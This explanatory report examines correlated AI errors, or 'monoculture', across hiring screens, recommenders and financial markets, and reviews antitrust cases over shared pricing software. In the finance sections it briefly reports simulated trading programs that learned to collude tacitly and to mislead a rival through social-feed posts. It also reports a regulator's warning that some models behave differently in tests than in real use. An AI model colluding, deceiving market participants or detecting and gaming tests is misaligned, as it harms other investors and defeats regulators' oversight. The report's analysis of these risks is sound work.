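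Only 42 models served more than one company, and very few of these people applied to two companies that shared one. But pymetrics kept each person's game results for 330 days and fed them to every model that assessed that person. Models that give similar weight to the same game results will tend to reject the same people. Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar with Kathleen Creel* describes related experiments on US census data, in which sharing training data consistently made outcomes more alike.

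For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The rate at which applicants were rejected by every company they applied to matched what independent decisions would produce. Some of those companies probably used screening software too, but not all from the same vendor.

The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 real applicants through 495 of its models. Even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. Because people do not apply for every job, the researchers then limited each person to positions linked to those they had actually applied for. An applicant then needed 25 applications to bring the chance of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

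These figures measure coinciding rejections, but the study had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, so it can't show how many of those rejections were mistakes. Some of the people rejected everywhere may have suited none of the jobs. Most people in the data applied for only one pymetrics position, and anyone the models rejected could still find work at an employer that didn't use them, so the 4% is not the share of people shut out of the labour market. The study also doesn't show how the rate changes as more employers adopt the models, because every employer in it already used them.

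### Different models, same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often different models make the same mistakes, using two sets of multiple-choice questions, one answered by 349 models and the other by 71. In the smaller group, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed. In the larger group, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when different companies had built them.

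Multiple-choice tests can exaggerate how much models have in common. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that the largest pattern across 24 models, apart from overall skill, was a tendency to pick particular answer letters. When Ali moved the answers around, the pattern stayed with the letters. It also depended on a single small model.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested more recent models by asking them which of two responses is better, a format that avoids answer letters. The average error correlation was 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three rival companies. These models were right 91–93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent models would. Five older and smaller models were right only 66% of the time and had an error correlation of 0.20.

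Models whose errors are more correlated can still make fewer mistakes in common. These error rates and correlations imply that two of the strong models would both be wrong on about 5% of cases, and two of the weak ones on about 16%. When an employer switches to a better model, its errors can become more like its rivals' even as fewer people are wrongly rejected by every employer. An investigator who reported only the correlation would miss that reduction.

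The correlation also varies greatly between tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The correlation between Claude and Gemini was 0.74 in that study but only 0.12 in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which used 62 tasks and found an average of 0.90 among a group of other models. A regulator therefore can't apply a correlation measured on exam questions or forecasts to hiring.

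*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* simulated hiring by 20 firms. Each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank real CVs and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview at any firm, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had decided independently.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, asked ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, to choose between pairs of invented applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. Random choices would exclude about 1% of applicants. The models excluded 5.6% before the further training that turns them into assistants, and 17.3% after it.

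Most of the increase arose because the further training made the models agree more about skills and experience, so much of it may reflect sound judgement. But the training also made most of the models less favourable to older applicants. The finished models excluded 20.1% of the older group and 14.5% of the younger. This gap raises questions under discrimination law, which applicants have already invoked against the hiring-software vendor Workday.

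Some researchers worry that models agree too little. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* contrasts the fear that one model will decide everything with the fear that many equally accurate models will treat the same person very differently. In the second case, an applicant's prospects would depend on which model an employer happened to buy. Reducing the correlation between models makes this problem worse, so zero correlation isn't an obvious target.

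### What people see, buy and write

A recommender, software that suggests products, films or posts, can broaden each person's choices while narrowing the population's. Suppose 1,000 readers each find two books a year by browsing, and no two readers choose the same book. Together they read 2,000 titles. If a recommender instead leads each reader to five books from the same list of 20, each person reads more widely, but the population reads only 20 titles.

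Dokyun Lee and Kartik Hosanagar found signs of this pattern in a randomised experiment, published in 2019, at a large North American online retailer. Recommendations based on what other customers had bought reduced the overall variety of products sold. Individual customers did not necessarily buy a narrower range, and some explored products new to them, but they tended to explore the same ones.

Writing with AI can have a similar effect. In a 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories and gave some of them ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, but these stories were more alike than those written without help. Each writer therefore has a reason to use the model, even if readers would prefer the greater variety that would result if fewer writers used it.

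Using several models may not restore the variety. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* cites 2025 work by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett, who found that different models' responses to creative tasks resemble each other much more than different people's do. It also cites a 2024 study in which code written by a language model was less varied than the code in its training data, at every setting the researchers tried.

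Less variety also makes it harder for a population to discover what is good. Hedden and Raghavan model people who choose one after another between two products, each picking the one with the better record so far. If the better product starts with a few bad reviews, everyone may abandon it, and no one learns that the reviews were unlucky. If several groups keep separate records, the product can survive in one of them. If each group has a 10% chance of wrongly abandoning the product, three independent groups will all abandon it only 0.1% of the time, compared with 10% for a population with one shared record. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, a population identifies the better product more often with separate records than with a shared one.

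They also point out that real platforms are less vulnerable than this model. Netflix, LinkedIn and Google deliberately show some uncertain options to learn about them. People who have unusual tastes or ignore the suggestions also test other options, without the platform having to promote them.

This evidence doesn't show how widely a system must be used before the loss of variety becomes serious, which a regulator would need to know. The retail experiment compared customers with and without recommendations at one shop, and the writing experiment compared stories written with and without help. Neither varied the share of shops or writers using the same system.

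### The case that monoculture is mostly harmless

Hedden and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* reviews the objections to monoculture and rejects several. Raghavan helped prove the 2021 theorem, so the paper partly reassesses that result's importance.

It mainly disputes the claim that shared models shut more people out of work. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people go without a job whether or not the employers share a model. Under a shared model, a person the first employer passes over may be the next employer's top choice among those left, because the first employer has already hired whoever ranked higher. With three candidates, two jobs and random rankings, each candidate has a one in three chance of missing out either way, which is 2 of the 6 possible shared rankings or 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate ones.

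Sharing one model makes it more likely that a whole group is shut out if every available model has an extreme bias against some group, but it can make this less likely if none does. Critics might object that a shared model is more likely to shut out a group, since one model is more likely to be biased against it than all 90 are. Hedden and Raghavan answer that people can miss out without coming last in anyone's ranking. If every employer ranks someone second and each has a different favourite, that person gets no job. Bias may also be easier to find and correct in one model than in 90.

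Monoculture might still leave the same people out of work every year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a decent model's rankings change as people gain experience and qualifications, and that separate models can also exclude the same person repeatedly. They also doubt that fairness entitles every candidate to some chance of a job when some are better qualified than others.

They also find no clear case against a single model on the grounds that it gives people less control over their prospects. Separate models favour people who can send more applications, who tend to be wealthier. In the simulations in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when employers ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely when employers shared a model. A single model may encourage people to game its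 scoring, but an applicant can also pick one employer and game that employer's separate model.

When employers all use the same model, the applicants it rates highly benefit. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg model a market in which these applicants get offers from every employer and can take the best one.

Two objections to sharing a model remain, and both concern information. Separate models can together draw on more evidence about candidates, and they lead organisations to try more of the people and products whose quality is uncertain. Hedden and Raghavan consider the failure to explore perhaps the most compelling objection. In their simulated job markets, separate models produced better hires than one ordinary shared model, even though competition for the same people forced employers to try some lower-ranked candidates.

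A combined model could recover much of what is lost. When Hedden and Raghavan averaged all the employers' separate assessments into one score, the shared score produced better hires than the separate models did. But someone would have to collect all that information, which they acknowledge may be impractical. They also expect competition to limit the damage, because a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom the shared model overlooks.

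The argument about exclusion works best where the number of places is fixed. It shows that the total number of people without jobs need not rise, but individual applicants may still be worse off. An applicant wrongly rejected by one vendor's models may need 25 applications instead of ten, and may be out of work for longer, even if someone else gets a job sooner as a result. The argument does not apply where decision-makers use a pass mark and the number of places is not fixed. If every bank used the same model to decide who may open an account, an error could leave a customer without one, and no one else would gain an account. Hedden and Raghavan accept that the argument does not apply to film awards, where every jury can choose the same actor.

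### What one firm's audit cannot show

In the ten-employer example, an accurate audit of any one employer would show that it wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants, whichever row of the table describes the market. The audit therefore cannot distinguish a market that excludes almost nobody from one that excludes 20,000 people in every 100,000. To tell them apart, an investigator needs to know how often the models in use wrongly reject the same people, and what share of each person's opportunities depends on those models.

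The investigator can measure error correlation by running the same set of applications through every vendor's model and comparing the mistakes. Deciding which rejections are mistakes is difficult because employers rarely learn how well a rejected applicant would have done. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used human ratings of 450 pairs of CVs and job descriptions as its standard, though human raters can be wrong too. An authority could instead arrange interviews for a random sample of rejected applicants. Without a standard for identifying mistakes, an authority can measure only how often the models reject the same people, as in the pymetrics study.

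The average share of opportunities that a model covers across a whole market can mislead, because people apply for different jobs. Suppose a model screens half of all vacancies, and each person applies for ten at random. Some people will by chance apply mostly to employers that use the model. On average, all ten employers then wrongly reject 0.12% of qualified people, about nineteen times the 0.0064% in the table, where each person applied to exactly five employers that use the model. If the model's vendor dominates one occupation or city, people looking for work there face a much higher risk. Coverage therefore has to be measured for each group of people who compete for the same jobs, just as adoption by petrol stations has to be measured by town.

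Official records rarely show how the same person fared with different organisations. Large US employers report the make-up of their workforce to the government each year, but Bommasani and colleagues point out that these reports contain only anonymous totals, so no one can use them to trace an applicant from one employer to the next. Vendors hold records that allow this for their own clients, and Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain them. Bone and colleagues want a central regulator to run standard tests across firms, because no one can tell from one vendor's records whether a rival's model rejects the same people.

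## Measuring the risk when many traders use similar AI

Similar trading systems may do no damage for years and then a great deal in one afternoon. Investigators may therefore lack the steady supply of outcomes they get from shared pricing software, which raises rents month after month, or from a shared hiring model, which rejects applicants every day. Because there may be no earlier harm to measure, a regulator has to understand how the damage would happen.

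### How one signal becomes a price collapse

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) models a loop among AI systems that manage people's investments. Systems that share market data and risk models place orders in the same direction. Their combined orders move the price because there are only so many buyers. Each system then checks its risk at the new price, which can lead it to sell again.

Suppose 100 funds each own a million shares in the same company, bought partly with borrowed money, and the price is $100 a share. Some of the funds use the same AI to read the news. The AI mistakes a harmless announcement for bad news, and each fund that uses it sells 200,000 shares. The other funds judge for themselves, and their purchases and sales cancel out. Every million shares sold pushes the price down by 50 cents. If the price falls below $94, lenders demand repayment from all 100 funds, and each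 has to sell another 100,000 shares.

| Funds using the AI | Shares sold on the signal (millions) | Price after those sales | Forced sales (millions) | Final price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | $99.90 | 0 | $99.90 |
| 10 | 2 | $99 | 0 | $99 |
| 50 | 10 | $95 | 0 | $95 |
| 80 | 16 | $92 | 10 | $87 |
| 100 | 20 | $90 | 10 | $85 |

Each user makes the same sale in every row. With one user, the price falls by ten cents, which hardly anyone would notice. Going from 10 users to 80, an eightfold increase, makes the price fall 13 times as far and forces the 20 funds that never used the AI to sell as well. If buyers become frightened and the forced sales move the price twice as far, it ends at $82, and a later recovery does not help the funds that sold at the bottom.

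In this market, forced selling begins with the 61st user, but that threshold depends on other features of the market. If the 80 users were divided equally among four AI systems that err independently, one system's mistake would lead 20 funds to sell and the price would fall by $2. The result would be the same if all 80 used the same system but only 20 owned this company's shares. If none of the funds had borrowed, the price would stop falling at $92. A regulator who knows the adoption rate also needs to know how similar the systems are, what their users own and how much those users have borrowed to estimate the danger.

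### August 2007 and May 2010

In the week of 6 August 2007, many American hedge funds that picked shares by computer suffered sudden, heavy losses. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, the economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo simulated a simple strategy of the kind these funds used, which buys shares that have recently done badly and bets against those that have done well. The strategy lost nearly 7% between Tuesday and Thursday and regained most of it on Friday. A fund that had borrowed several times its own money would have lost several times as much.

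Khandani and Lo inferred that at least one large fund had sold its portfolio in a hurry, perhaps because it needed cash to cover losses elsewhere. The sale moved prices against funds with similar portfolios, which then cut their own positions. Friday's rebound supports this account, since prices should recover from forced selling but not from bad news about the companies. However, they did not have the funds' trading records, so they inferred the crowding from returns. They presented their explanation as a hypothesis and did not identify the first seller.

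Investigators had much better data on the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell by about 5% in a few minutes and quickly recovered most of the loss. The US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, identified one investment company's program to sell about $4.1 billion of share-index futures. The program sold at a rate of 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought some of the futures and traded them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. Many other automated traders paused or withdrew, and almost no buyers remained. A five-second halt in futures trading stopped the fall in futures prices.

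The regulators found that many firms that normally stand ready to buy had pulled back at once. They did not find that many investors had sold because they shared a model or a portfolio. The crash is therefore good evidence that automated buyers can withdraw at the same time, but weak evidence about similar selling systems. Even with detailed records, establishing the causes took years. In 2015, US authorities charged a London trader with placing fake orders that they said had contributed to the crash.

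### A test on US fund holdings

Meng and Chen (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* that as AI spreads among investors, markets become more fragile at an accelerating rate. In their model, AI traders share some of their errors, and a wrong price can damage the underlying asset, for example by making it harder for a company to borrow. Each dollar of initial error causes r dollars of further error, which causes r² dollars more, and so on. The total error is 1/(1−r) times the initial error.

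Meng and Chen use the formula r = φρβ/λ, where φ is the adoption rate, ρ is the correlation between AI traders' signals, β is the strength of the feedback from price to value, and λ is how far an order of a given size moves the price. They estimate that r lies between 0.15 and 0.35, so a price fall of 10% would grow to between 11.8% and 15.4%. If r rose to 0.7, the same fall would grow to 33%.

The model's account of market depth, a market's capacity to absorb orders, is inconsistent. λ falls as adoption rises, which Meng and Chen describe as a loss of depth. But they also define λ as the inverse of depth, so a lower λ means a deeper market, in which each order moves the price less. Losses can still accelerate because of the 1/(1−r) term, but the formula does not show that AI adoption reduces market depth.

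Meng and Chen used the share holdings that large US investment managers must report every quarter. Their data cover 99.5 million holdings by 10,957 managers from 2013 to 2024, and they compared the portfolios of managers with at least $500 million. Their similarity score is zero for two managers with no shares in common and one for two with identical portfolios. They date the first wave of modern AI in asset management to late 2016. The average score rose from 0.089 before that to 0.100 from then until 2022, and reached 0.131 during two quarters of the pandemic in 2020.

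Portfolios could have become more alike for other reasons, such as the growth of index funds or of a few giant technology companies. To isolate the effect of AI, Meng and Chen predicted each manager's adoption of AI from how much of its portfolio before 2016 was in the 50 most widely held shares and how similar other managers' portfolios later became. But a manager who already held the most popular shares might come to resemble others as those companies grew, with or without AI. Meng and Chen controlled for index investing and the largest companies, and found that the early holdings did not predict convergence before 2016, but they still claim only "suggestive causal evidence".

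Even a firm causal result would show only that AI makes holdings more alike at the end of each quarter. Quarter-end holdings data don't show how many buyers were present during a crash or how fast anyone sold. The paper's minute-by-minute crash figures come from its model, because Meng and Chen did not have the trading records. They also infer an adoption rate of about 70% from the trend in portfolio similarity, even though adoption is supposed to explain that trend.

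They then simulated 500 institutions over about 20 years. The worst fall in price was 13.8% when 10% of institutions used AI and their signals had a correlation parameter of 0.3, and 39.8% when 90% used AI and the parameter was 0.7. Because both settings changed, this comparison does not isolate the effect of adoption. Other theorists dispute that risk always rises with adoption. *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (2026) presents a model in which the effect reverses direction between market conditions. Similarly, Ross and colleagues found that AI traders improved prices when their shared information was sound.

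### Whether language models follow the crowd

Researchers at the Federal Reserve have tested language models in a classic herding experiment. Each trader receives a private clue about an asset's value, sees what earlier traders did, and then buys, sells or waits. A trader who ignores the clue and follows the others is herding. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports that the models herded less than people and relied mostly on their own clues. But when the researchers explicitly told them to maximise profit, the models could be led to herd when following others was profitable.

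This result is reassuring about copying, but systems can sell together without copying each other. The funds in the example did this because they received the same news and misread it in the same way. The experiment gives traders different clues, so it leaves out the situation that makes similar AI dangerous.

Two other experiments suggest how models could outperform people individually and still fail together. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) put models in a type of market where people usually create bubbles. Most of the models kept prices near the asset's true value, although a few produced mild bubbles. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) had models respond to a price that their own decisions moved. The models reproduced the broad patterns of human markets but varied less in their behaviour than people did.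 If traders vary less, fewer may be willing to buy when the rest want to sell.

Other findings suggest more herding. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes two such studies. In one, models copied analysts' ratings that researchers had put in the models' instructions. In the other, optimism spread among up to 1,000 simulated investors and inflated bubbles. Nobody has tested which behaviour dominates in live markets.

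AI traders could also do harm by trading too little. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which AI systems colluded without explicit coordination. The economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji have simulated this with self-teaching programs that know more than the rest of the market about an asset's value. The programs learned to hold back rather than compete by trading heavily on what they knew, which would have quickly moved the price towards the true value. Holding back kept their profits high at other investors' expense. Some programs did so because heavy trading would provoke retaliation. Others had lost money on heavy trades through bad luck and stopped trying them. Like the simulations of pricing programs, the study does not establish the adoption rate at which collusion would begin in a real market.

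Some AI trading practices do harm even when only one trader uses them. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reviews another simulation, in which a trading program that controlled posts on a social feed learned to mislead a rival that traded on public mood. This raised the program's profit by about 50%. A regulator can look for that behaviour by testing a single system.

### What central banks know about adoption

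The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warned that traders might take increasingly correlated positions if they relied on the same few models or data sets, or if their own models converged on similar designs. In a crisis they might all sell at once, since no firm takes full account of how its own sales affect the market. The Bank also said that better risk management through AI could leave fewer firms exposed to a sudden fall. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has noted that AI could make investors' portfolios less alike by helping managers tailor them to each client.

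The Bank's conversations with high-frequency traders and computer-driven hedge funds were somewhat reassuring. These firms mostly built their own models, kept people involved in decisions where they used the more complex ones, and had found no single technique that beat the others. If that is still true, many of them use different AI from one another.

Published adoption figures do not measure how much trading similar AI systems control. Meng and Chen cite a survey in which about 91% of hedge funds used AI tools or planned to, and estimates that algorithms of all kinds account for 60–80% of share trading. In the Bank's 2024 survey of UK financial firms, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making but only 2% were fully autonomous, and these figures cover everything from fraud detection to customer service.

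The Bank listed its sources for monitoring AI in markets: its survey, conversations with firms, general market data and outside research. It planned to get more survey responses from underrepresented sectors. The list does not include a register of which models each trader uses or a measure of how similarly those models react. The FSB's 2025 report on monitoring AI adoption described authorities' efforts as early, with gaps in data and no shared definitions. In June 2026 the FSB began consulting on sound practices for firms that adopt AI, which GFMA (2026), a financial industry association, broadly supported. Even if every firm followed good practices, regulators would still not know how similar the firms' systems are.

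Officials have since become more concerned, although AI does little trading on its own. In the speech *Agents of change* (2026), Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen when many AI agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The same month, professional traders said in St. Clair's *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (2026) that fears of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would keep people in the job for a while.

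### Why calm markets are weak evidence of safety

High rents show up in ordinary months, but a crash happens only after a shock, and years may pass without one. Suppose a regulator thinks traders' AI systems are equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Dangerous systems cause a crash whenever there is a large shock, which happens on average in one year out of ten, and safe systems never cause one. If three years pass without a crash, the regulator should lower its estimate of the chance that the systems are dangerous only from 50% to 42%, because even dangerous systems would have a 73% chance of causing no crash in that time. After ten years without a crash, the estimate would still be 26%.

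Years without damage are also evidence of safety only if adoption was already high. If most traders adopted the systems a year ago, a ten-year record contains one relevant year, and the chance that the systems are dangerous falls only to 47%. This is a reason to consider timing separately from evidence of past damage.

Calm markets can also increase the eventual damage. Many funds decide how much to buy based on how much prices have moved recently. A fund that accepts a typical daily gain or loss of $10 million can hold $500 million of shares that move by 2% a day. If the daily movement drops to 1%, it can hold $1 billion, so it has twice as much to sell in a crisis. In Meng and Chen's model, high adoption makes prices steadier on ordinary days but makes extreme falls worse. With their settings, judging the danger by ordinary price movements would underestimate it by about 30%.

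Regulators could look for similar behaviour before a crisis. One established measure compares the share of funds selling a particular stock with the share selling across the market. If half of all fund trades are sales but 80 of the 100 funds trading one stock are selling it, the excess is 30 percentage points. Chance would explain about four of those points. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that applied such measures to live trading by AI agents.

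A regulator who compares only the everyday predictions of AI traders could miss the danger of their similarity. *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (2026) presents a model in which AI traders represent market conditions internally in similar ways and so fail to detect the same warning signs. Their forecasts may differ on ordinary days and converge under stress, and the market becomes fragile before the systems are identical.

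### What stress tests and simulations can supply

In a stress test, a supervisor invents a shock instead of waiting for one. Suppose it asks each of the 100 funds what it would do after the false announcement. A fund with the AI would plan to sell 200,000 shares, expect to move the price by ten cents and conclude that it was safe. The supervisor adds up the plans of all 80 funds that use the AI and finds that the price would fall to $92. It then asks all 100 funds what they would do at that price. The answers show the forced sales and the fall to $87, which no fund could have predicted from its own records.

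The Bank of England has already run a multi-round exercise in which firms responded to a shock and then to one another's actions. With AI traders, a supervisor would have to run the systems themselves, because the firms' managers may not know how the systems would react. The Bank has been moving in this direction. In April 2026, after Parliament's Treasury Committee accused it of a "wait-and-see" approach, the Bank replied that it was already running scenarios and simulations focused on herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). By October it was considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector (Claims Journal, *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*, 2026).

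In a simulated market, unlike a real one, researchers can raise the adoption rate from 20% to 50% to 80% while keeping the shock, the borrowing and the number of buyers the same. In June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, was still building such a market with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. In BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), language models act as portfolio managers. The partners plan to compare these models with traders that follow simple rules, look for what makes their decisions correlate, and examine whether the models amplify stress.

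Simulations can also show that a remedy might backfire. When Meng and Chen added a rule that slowed trading, fast AI traders withdrew, slower ones could not replace them, and the worst losses grew. But that result depends on the behavior programmed into each trader, and a real market might respond differently.

Regulators can reduce this uncertainty by testing the systems that firms actually use and comparing the simulated trades with real ones, although trades in calm markets cannot confirm how the systems would behave in a crash. Breeden also warned that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use, so a good result gives less assurance if the systems can detect that the crisis is simulated. A test can still reveal a danger that years of calm trading have hidden.

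## Checking whether competition law reaches the harm

Competition law mostly prohibits particular acts, such as agreeing on prices or shutting out rivals, and otherwise lets firms charge what customers will pay. Proof that prices rise as more firms adopt pricing software therefore does not show that any of them has broken the law. Competition law is also mainly useful against this kind of harm, because employers who reject the same applicants, or funds that sell the same shares, may be competing as much as they did before.

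Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main US competition statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, but courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. In a case about shared pricing software, a court has to decide whether the users agreed with one another and whether it can condemn that agreement without proof of its effects. If it needs proof, it must decide whether to count one firm's effects or the combined effects of all the adopters.

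### Did the users agree?

Section 1 does not apply to a firm that acts alone. If twenty landlords each buy the same program for their own reasons and rents go up, they have acted alike without agreeing. Lawyers call this parallel conduct, and it is lawful even if each landlord knows what the others are doing and expects them to charge more too. Section 1 therefore does not generally cover tacit collusion, the apparent cause of the higher margins at German petrol stations.

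The antitrust scholar Donald Turner gave a classic defence of this rule in 1962. He argued that when a market has only a few sellers, none can sensibly set a price without considering how the others will respond, and a court cannot write a workable order telling them to stop considering it. Firms can, however, obey an order not to make agreements.

Conspirators rarely put their agreement in writing, so US courts let plaintiffs infer it from parallel conduct plus a further sign of coordination, called a "plus factor". A plus factor might be a motive to fix prices, behaviour that would make no sense for a firm acting alone, or evidence of a traditional conspiracy, such as meetings where rivals exchange assurances. Defendants usually ask the court to dismiss the case before either side gathers evidence. At that stage the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only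 whether they make an agreement plausible, so a plaintiff whose case survives must still prove the agreement.

Most cases about shared software allege a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The supplier is the hub, its contracts with competing users are the spokes, and an agreement among the users is the rim. If the plaintiff cannot prove that agreement, it has shown only that several competitors buy from the same supplier.

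#### Two hotel cases about one supplier

Cendyn, a technology company, licenses a program called GuestRev that recommends room prices to hotels. Guests of hotels on the Las Vegas Strip sued Cendyn and several hotel operators, alleging that the software had inflated prices. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the guests in August 2025 in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (available on FindLaw).

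The guests originally claimed that the hotels agreed among themselves to use the software and follow its recommendations. The trial judge found too little to suggest such an agreement, and the guests dropped that claim on appeal. The hotels had begun using the software at different times, Caesars in 2004 and others about a decade later. The guests also did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another.

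The remaining claim was that the separate licences had together raised prices. The Ninth Circuit replied that antitrust law gives courts no way to assess independent licences "in the aggregate". The court compared Cendyn to a research firm that tells several hotels that gamblers like to sleep late. Each hotel might then charge extra for a late check-out, but would still want to win guests from the others.

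The comparison works for software that only describes customers, but less well for a program that reacts instantly to rivals' prices. In Harrington's two-firm example, such a program raised both firms' prices without any agreement. The court in *Gibson* said its analysis might change if a supplier shared the hotels' confidential information. It did not decide whether a firm restrains trade by giving a supplier binding control over its prices.

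The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* criticizes the ruling for exempting a whole class of agreements from any inquiry into whether they are reasonable. The guests raised a similar point when they asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The Court declined in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026).

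Three months later, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit allowed a similar case against the same supplier, Cendyn, to continue in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026). Guests of casino hotels in Atlantic City alleged that the hotels used to keep room prices low to attract gamblers, who brought in most of the profit, but stopped once they used Cendyn's software. The trial judge had dismissed the case for lack of a rim, meaning an agreement among the hotels themselves. The Third Circuit reversed, holding that the guests had alleged enough to support a finding that the hotels conspired through the software. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) notes that no federal appeals court had previously let a claim of algorithmic price fixing past a motion to dismiss.

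The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the two courts read the complaint differently. The trial judge thought it did not allege any pooling of the hotels' data, while the Third Circuit read it as alleging that the software processed each hotel's private data "along with" its competitors'.

#### The RealPage cases

Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 of the largest US apartment owners and managers in late 2022, alleging that RealPage's software helped landlords collude on rents. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements that ended the combined class action in October 2026. Because of the settlements, no court will decide in that case whether the landlords fixed prices.

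The US government and a group of states brought their own case in 2024. The Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al.* (2025) covers claims that landlords unlawfully shared sensitive data through RealPage and agreed to use its software to align their rents. Under section 2 of the Sherman Act, the plaintiffs also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software.

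The federal government settled with RealPage, and a judge in North Carolina approved the deal in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. RealPage then argued that the deal left nothing for the states to win. The states asked the court to reject this argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Around 1 October the court refused to dismiss the case, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026). Illinois and eight other states are still seeking an order to stop RealPage and its clients from sharing private information and coordinating rents. The states allege, among other things, that RealPage pushed managers to accept its recommendations automatically, according to Oregon's announcement, *Court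 Sides with Attorney General Rayfield, Allows RealPage Rent-Pricing Case to Move Forward* (Nguyen, 2026).

In New Jersey's separate case, the judge explained in detail how shared software can point to an agreement. The state alleges that landlords gave RealPage private information such as occupancy, discounts and the rents in signed leases. RealPage's programs allegedly used this pooled information to set a rent range for each type of apartment, never recommended a rent below the range and often recommended one above it. Landlords had to explain in writing why they wanted to depart from a recommendation, and RealPage staff posed as renters and phoned buildings to check what they charged.

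Arleo (2026), in *Platkin v. RealPage*, held that these facts plausibly suggested an agreement among the landlords. A landlord would give confidential data to a program that uses the data to advise its rivals only if it knew that the rivals were giving theirs too. Some landlords had also allegedly helped RealPage recruit other landlords. A firm would normally keep a useful competitive tool from its rivals, unless the tool works better when they use it too.

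The defendants objected that the landlords had signed up at different times. Arleo answered that rivals can join a conspiracy one by one, as long as each knows the plan and goes along with it. This matters for software whose users adopt it gradually. Vickers (2026) reports in *Kentucky AG beats RealPage, landlords' motion to dismiss US antitrust claims* that Kentucky's hub-and-spoke claims also survived.

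Data sharing reasonably suggests that the landlords had a common plan for rents, but it is not conclusive. A landlord might decide that better forecasts are worth the loss of secrecy, whatever its rivals charge. Banks send their customers' payment records to credit bureaus, which help rival banks judge borrowers, but this does not mean that the banks have agreed on interest rates. New Jersey will still have to prove that the landlords had a common plan.

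#### Why some claims survived

| | Las Vegas hotels | Atlantic City hotels | New Jersey landlords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of an agreement among users | Dropped on appeal | Yes | Yes |
| Alleged use of rivals' private data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recommendations allegedly followed | 90% | 90% | 90% or more in some instances |
| Result | Dismissed | Can continue | Claim of an agreement can continue |

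Users allegedly followed the software at similar rates in all three cases, so these rates do not explain why the results differed. The courts allowed claims where the plaintiffs alleged both an agreement and a pool of private data. The two appeals courts also answered different questions. The Ninth Circuit assumed that the hotels had not agreed, because the guests had dropped that claim, while the Third Circuit had to decide whether an agreement was plausible.

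Software that works from public information may therefore escape section 1 at any adoption rate. The law required the German petrol stations to publish every price change, so they did not need to pool confidential data. When the supplier doesn't pool data, Harrington's adoption-rate test could provide evidence of an agreement, though not proof.

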